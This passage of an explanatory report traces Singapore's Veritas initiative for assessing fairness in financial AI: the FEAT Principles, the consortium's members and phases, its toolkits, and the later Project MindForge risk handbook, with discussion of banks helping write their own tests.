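A bank that uses no fairness metrics still makes value judgements about fairness, but without recording them. Any cut-off produces some gap between groups, whether or not anyone calculates it. Once the bank has written down that it chose equal odds and why, an expert can check whether the model does what the bank intended, and other people can dispute whether that choice was fair. They might argue that equal odds was the wrong choice for group B, or that the bank chose it because the model would pass. McCalman preferred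 system owners to state their fairness objectives during design, which would make it harder to pick a metric to suit the results.

The reply seems right but incomplete, because people outside the bank can dispute only the choices they can see. McCalman suggested sharing parts of an assessment with affected customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public, and hoped that firms would begin to publish them. But the method was voluntary, and banks have reasons to keep an assessment private, since it reveals a system's objectives, its performance and the profile of the bank's customers. For this reason, the Veritas team used synthetic and open data in its published case studies. The taxi driver could ask the bank which data lowered the score, but would probably never learn which fairness metric the bank had chosen.

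## The announcement of Veritas in November 2019 and what followed

MAS announced Veritas at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 13 November 2019, a year and a day after it had published the FEAT Principles at the previous festival. MAS (2019) said the framework would give financial institutions "a verifiable way" to build the principles into their AIDA systems. A consortium of 17 members would develop it, and MAS invited other organisations to join.

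The consortium was to produce open source tools. MAS wanted them to work across countries and lines of business, such as retail banking and corporate finance. The work would start with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection. These uses of AIDA affect which offers customers see, whether they can borrow, and whether a bank or insurer treats a payment or claim as suspicious.

MAS expected a report on the consortium's findings in the second half of 2020. Tan's article in The Edge Singapore gave the date as mid-2020.

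### Veritas and the National AI Strategy

Heng Swee Keat, Singapore's deputy prime minister and finance minister, presented Veritas at the Singapore FinTech Festival, in the speech that launched the country's National AI Strategy (Heng, 2019). He said that Singapore aimed to be a leader in developing and deploying AI by 2030. The government had already committed more than S$500 million to AI research and related activities.

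*National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2019) lists the strategy's five initial national projects as freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border clearance. None is in finance, although the government counted finance among nine key sectors for AI. In another part of the strategy, on a "progressive and trusted environment" for AI, the government promised governance frameworks for particular sectors, including Veritas for finance.

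Heng argued that engineers ask whether something can be done and entrepreneurs ask whether it can make money, but that people now also had to ask whether and how it should be done. Heng said that good governance creates a safe and trusted environment in which innovation can grow. Heng then gave Veritas as the example of how the government was doing more to support the adoption of AI in finance, so Veritas was meant to help banks use more models as well as to find unfair ones.

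Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says that firms found it hard to put the FEAT Principles into practice because "translating philosophical concepts into mathematical and scientific language is a daunting exercise". It adds that these difficulties had curtailed the industry's adoption of AIDA, which Veritas was meant to accelerate.

The passage gives no figures for this effect, and banks were clearly still using AIDA, as the applications for MAS's grants show. But the explanation is plausible for some projects, since a compliance department that has to approve a loan model may well delay it if it has no way to show that the model meets Principle 1.

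The government also had a reason to favour this explanation, because it makes fairness and growth appear to require the same thing. Heng did not discuss that the two sometimes conflict, as an honest assessment can lead a bank to withdraw a profitable model.

### Who joined and what they were to do

The 14 financial institutions were ten banks and four insurers:

| Type | Founding members of the Veritas consortium |
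|---|---|
| Banks | Bank of China, BNP Paribas, BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, MUFG Bank, Standard Chartered, Unionbank of the Philippines, United Overseas Bank (UOB) |
| Insurers | AXA, Ping An, Prudential Assurance Company Singapore, Swiss Re |
| Others | MAS, SGInnovate, EY |

EY, an accounting and consulting firm, was to work with MAS on the framework, develop the metrics for the FEAT Principles and write the report. SGInnovate, a government-backed company that supports technology start-ups, was to bring in AI experts from abroad to talk with the members. MAS scheduled the first session for two days after the announcement. The speakers were Nicolas Chapados, co-founder of the Canadian company Element AI, and Simon Chesterman, dean of law at the National University of Singapore. Element AI later joined the technical work.

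DBS, Standard Chartered and UOB each had an executive on the FEAT Committee. So did OCBC, Allianz and the Singapore Exchange, but they are not on the list of Veritas's founding members. Only two of the ten banks, DBS and UOB, are Singaporean. The international membership suited a project whose tools were meant to work under different countries' laws. As with the FEAT Committee, no consumer body took part.

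A day after the announcement, HSBC (2019) explained its reasons for joining. Andy Maguire, then the bank's global chief operating officer, said HSBC could experiment in Singapore and then take the common principles to other markets. Rakshit Kapoor, its chief data officer, expected the work to improve HSBC's contact with regulators around the world and add to its know-how and intellectual property, but said customers would benefit most. The commercial reasons are easier to believe than the claim about customers because they are more specific. A bank that operates in dozens of countries would save money if one method of assessment satisfied several regulators.

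### Hardoon's account of the plan

David Hardoon, who had co-chaired the FEAT Committee and was now MAS's special adviser on AI, described the plan in an interview. Veritas would supply common components, while the thresholds could vary by firm and by country. In the case of the loan model, every bank could use the same code to calculate the gap in approval rates between two groups. A bank in Singapore might then investigate any gap above ten points, and a bank in the Philippines any gap above five. (These figures are only illustrations.)

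According to Hardoon, Veritas was always going to leave firms, or the law of the country where they operated, to set the minimum threshold that the FEAT Principles lacked.

Hardoon denied that any case of discrimination had prompted Veritas. His denial fits MAS's 2018 announcements and the government's stated aim of faster adoption, but it is weak evidence that no discrimination had occurred. There was no agreed way to measure a gap between groups, so a bank could have used an unfair model for years without anyone noticing, even the applicants it refused.

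Hardoon also said that MAS did not want to dictate to firms. MAS chose to develop the tests with the firms that would use them, rather than write them itself and tell banks to run them.

### Whether firms should help write their own test

The main argument for this arrangement is that banks know things a regulator would struggle to find out alone, such as which data a loan model uses, which records they keep after refusing a loan and how long a check takes. The consortium used this knowledge in its first phase. McCalman reported that banks on the team internally assessed some of their own systems to make sure that the published case studies were informative about real ones. Outside researchers could not have done this without access to confidential files.

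Firms are also more likely to use a method they helped design. A small insurer with no fairness specialists gets the method and code for free, and larger members can compare approaches before paying to develop their own.

A bank that helps write a test benefits if the test is cheap to run and its own models pass. Without falsifying anything, it can favour metrics that suit its business or argue that a stricter check would be impractical, and the regulator may be unable to contradict it. MAS also took on a conflict of its own, because after helping to create the method, it might find it awkward to tell a bank that a good result under that method was not good enough.

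Publication reduces the first risk. Anyone can read the white papers and run the code, so a metric with a calculation error in the banks' favour would probably not last long. Gradient Institute, which had no loan models to defend, also helped write the fairness method. But a bank can still keep its own choices of metric and threshold private.

The method is voluntary, and CNPLaw noted that it imposed no regulatory obligations, which limits the harm a lenient test could do. But a bank that passes its own test may still present the result to customers or its board as proof of fairness, and few customers or directors could judge how demanding the test was.

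The arrangement was reasonable for developing the calculations, because they required the banks' knowledge and outsiders could check them. It was less suitable for deciding how much disadvantage is acceptable, because that depends on what banks owe their customers, and MAS was the only founding member with a duty to protect those customers.

### Phase one: fairness in lending and marketing

On 28 May 2020, MAS announced that two teams would develop fairness metrics in the first phase of Veritas (*"Fairness Metrics" To Aid Responsible AI Adoption In Financial Services*, Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2020). UOB and Element AI would work on credit risk scoring. HSBC, Gradient Institute and Firemark Labs, the innovation lab of the Australian insurer IAG, would work on customer marketing. By then eight more organisations had joined the initiative, for a total of 25.

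This project was narrower than the one MAS had announced six months earlier. It left out fraud detection, as well as ethics, accountability and transparency, three of the four parts of FEAT. MAS said later phases would add more uses.

Starting with fairness made sense because researchers already had metrics for it. It is harder to measure whether a bank has followed its own code of conduct, the subject of Principle 5. Credit scoring was also a good first case because, as MAS noted, it affects most customers of financial institutions.

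MAS promised a white paper and open source code by the end of 2020. Firms would be able to run the code on their own systems. MAS also planned to offer it as a service on APIX, an online platform where financial institutions can find FinTech firms, so that technology providers could check models for their clients. Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's chief FinTech officer, called Veritas the first industry-wide collaboration to offer a mathematical way to validate systems against the FEAT Principles, and hoped it would speed up the adoption of AI "in the right direction".

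The results came out on 6 January 2021, less than a week late. They were two white papers, one on the five-part method and one with the case studies, and code for both uses. In *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), MAS predicted that customers would benefit because financial services delivered by AIDA would become fairer. CNPLaw commented two months later that it remained to be seen how the fairness principles would fare beyond simulated studies.

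MAS covered only fairness in the first phase of Veritas and left ethics, accountability and transparency to the second. Central Banking's *MAS completes first phase of AI ethics initiative*, a trade news report, overstated the result by describing it as a method for validating all four. It also named Amazon and Google among the technology firms in the consortium, which had earlier consisted almost entirely of banks and insurers.

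### Phase two: the rest of FEAT

In its January 2021 release, MAS said that phase two would develop methods for ethics, accountability and transparency in lending and marketing. It would also add two insurance uses, predictive underwriting for life and health products and fraud detection in claims. In predictive underwriting, an insurer uses a model to help decide whom to cover and on what terms.

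By June 2021, the plan had become more specific. According to Li's slides, lead members developed the use cases, other financial institutions gave feedback on them, and advisory members reviewed the white paper. The case studies would cover ethics and accountability in marketing and fraud detection, and transparency in credit scoring and marketing. In January, MAS had also included credit scoring for ethics and accountability, but the slides listed no such case study. The only software in the plan was for fairness and transparency.

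The consortium, which by then had 27 industry members, published five white papers on 4 February 2022. MAS said they contained a checklist covering all the FEAT principles for firms to use while developing a system, an improved fairness method, a method for ethics and accountability, a method for transparency, and case studies. The transparency method helps a firm decide whether it needs to explain a model's predictions, to whom, and in how much detail.

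The members divided the writing. Swiss Re and the consulting firm Accenture revised the fairness method and applied it to underwriting. UOB, AXA and Accenture worked on ethics and accountability, while Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software company Truera worked on transparency. Accenture and Bank of China built the first version of the Veritas Toolkit, a software package that automatically calculates fairness metrics, displays the results and connects to a firm's own systems.

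| Promise of November 2019 | Delivery by February 2022 |
|---|---|
| A report in the second half of 2020 | Two white papers in January 2021 and five more in February 2022 |
| Customer marketing | Fairness in 2021; ethics, accountability and transparency in 2022 |
| Risk scoring | Fairness in 2021; transparency in 2022 |
| Fraud detection | Ethics and accountability in 2022, for insurance claims |
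| Open source tools for checking systems against FEAT | Code and a toolkit for fairness only |

By this date, the consortium had covered all three of the original uses and written a method for every part of FEAT. The largest gap was in fraud detection, which MAS's release does not link to the fairness method. Fairness matters there too, because a model that flags honest claims from one group more often than from another would make the first group's customers wait longer for their money and put them under suspicion.

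### Toolkit 2.0 and the pilots

Software for the other three FEAT principles took another 16 months. On 26 June 2023, the consortium, which by then had 31 industry members, released version 2.0 of the toolkit. The new version improved the fairness assessment and added assessments of ethics, accountability and transparency, according to a law firm's note, *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2023). The release came about three and a half years after MAS had promised tools for evaluating systems against all four principles.

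Seven financial institutions had also tried fitting the Veritas method into their existing governance. The lessons they reported were mostly organisational: a firm needs one consistent framework across the countries where it operates, more governance for riskier systems, and training for staff who work with AI. The trial resolves part of CNPLaw's doubt, because it shows that firms could connect the method to their own procedures. The lessons in the law firm's summary do not include whether any firm found an unfair model or changed one, which would be the best evidence that the method helps customers.

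The consortium planned to spend the following years on training and persuading more firms to use the method. MAS had also worked with some suppliers of AI software to build the toolkit into their products. This could matter more than further white papers, because a bank that buys its loan model might then get the fairness test with it.

The tests have also spread beyond finance. In February 2022, MAS said it was working with IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission to include the toolkit in a testing framework for trustworthy AI in general. The AI Verify Foundation now lists Veritas's fairness and transparency tests as part of version 2.0 of its AI Verify Toolkit, open source software for testing AI systems against 11 ethical principles. The tests help users see the trade-offs between different thresholds. With the loan model, a bank could use one to see what happens to each group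 as it raises or lowers the score an applicant needs.

### MindForge and the toolkit of March 2026

MAS launched Project MindForge in June 2023, the same month the second Veritas toolkit came out. The project first looked at generative AI, which the loan and marketing models in the early Veritas case studies did not use. *MAS Project MindForge*, a guide by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes the project as "driven by the Veritas Initiative".

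The first phase, which ended in November 2023, produced a risk framework for generative AI with seven dimensions. Four of the dimensions reported by Mondo Visione cover the FEAT principles: fairness and bias, ethics and impact, accountability and governance, and transparency and explainability. The other three are monitoring and stability, legal and regulatory matters, and cyber and data security. Some of the risks in this broader framework concern the firm's own safety more than its treatment of customers.

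The second phase of MindForge extended the work to older kinds of AI and to AI agents. Rajah & Tann Asia lists 12 banks, eight insurers and four capital market firms as members, along with five industry associations and four technology and consulting companies. The members include six of the 14 financial institutions that founded Veritas: DBS, HSBC, MUFG Bank, Prudential, Standard Chartered and UOB. OCBC, which was not on the 2019 Veritas list, took part in both phases.

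On 20 March 2026, MAS (2026) announced the result, an AI Risk Management Toolkit. It consists mainly of a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice and a collection of case studies from financial institutions. A shorter handbook for executives had come out in November 2025. Linklaters counted 17 considerations in it, including keeping an inventory of AI uses, testing before launch, monitoring afterwards and checking products from outside suppliers.

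Veritas and MindForge use the word "toolkit" for different things. A data scientist can run the Veritas Toolkit on a loan model to measure the gap between two groups. The MindForge handbooks give managers guidance on who should approve the model, how to rate its risk and when to review it. A bank that followed them would still need a way to calculate fairness, and could use Veritas for that. MindForge does continue Veritas's practice of having MAS and the industry write guidance together.

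MindForge is also more closely tied to MAS's supervision than Veritas was at the start. The consortium arranged the handbook in four parts that match the draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management, and published it while MAS was still reviewing responses to the draft. Xinhua reported that the final Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Firms that must meet the new expectations therefore helped write the detailed advice on how to meet them. The earlier concern about firms setting their own test is stronger here, because MAS takes the Guidelines, unlike the Veritas method, into account when it supervises firms. But MAS writes the expectations itself, and has said that the handbook will change to reflect them.

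MAS also plans a workgroup of MindForge members and other practitioners to develop further resources, including ways to manage the risks of AI agents. The workgroup will be part of BuildFin.ai, a new MAS programme that brings financial institutions together with technology providers and research institutes.
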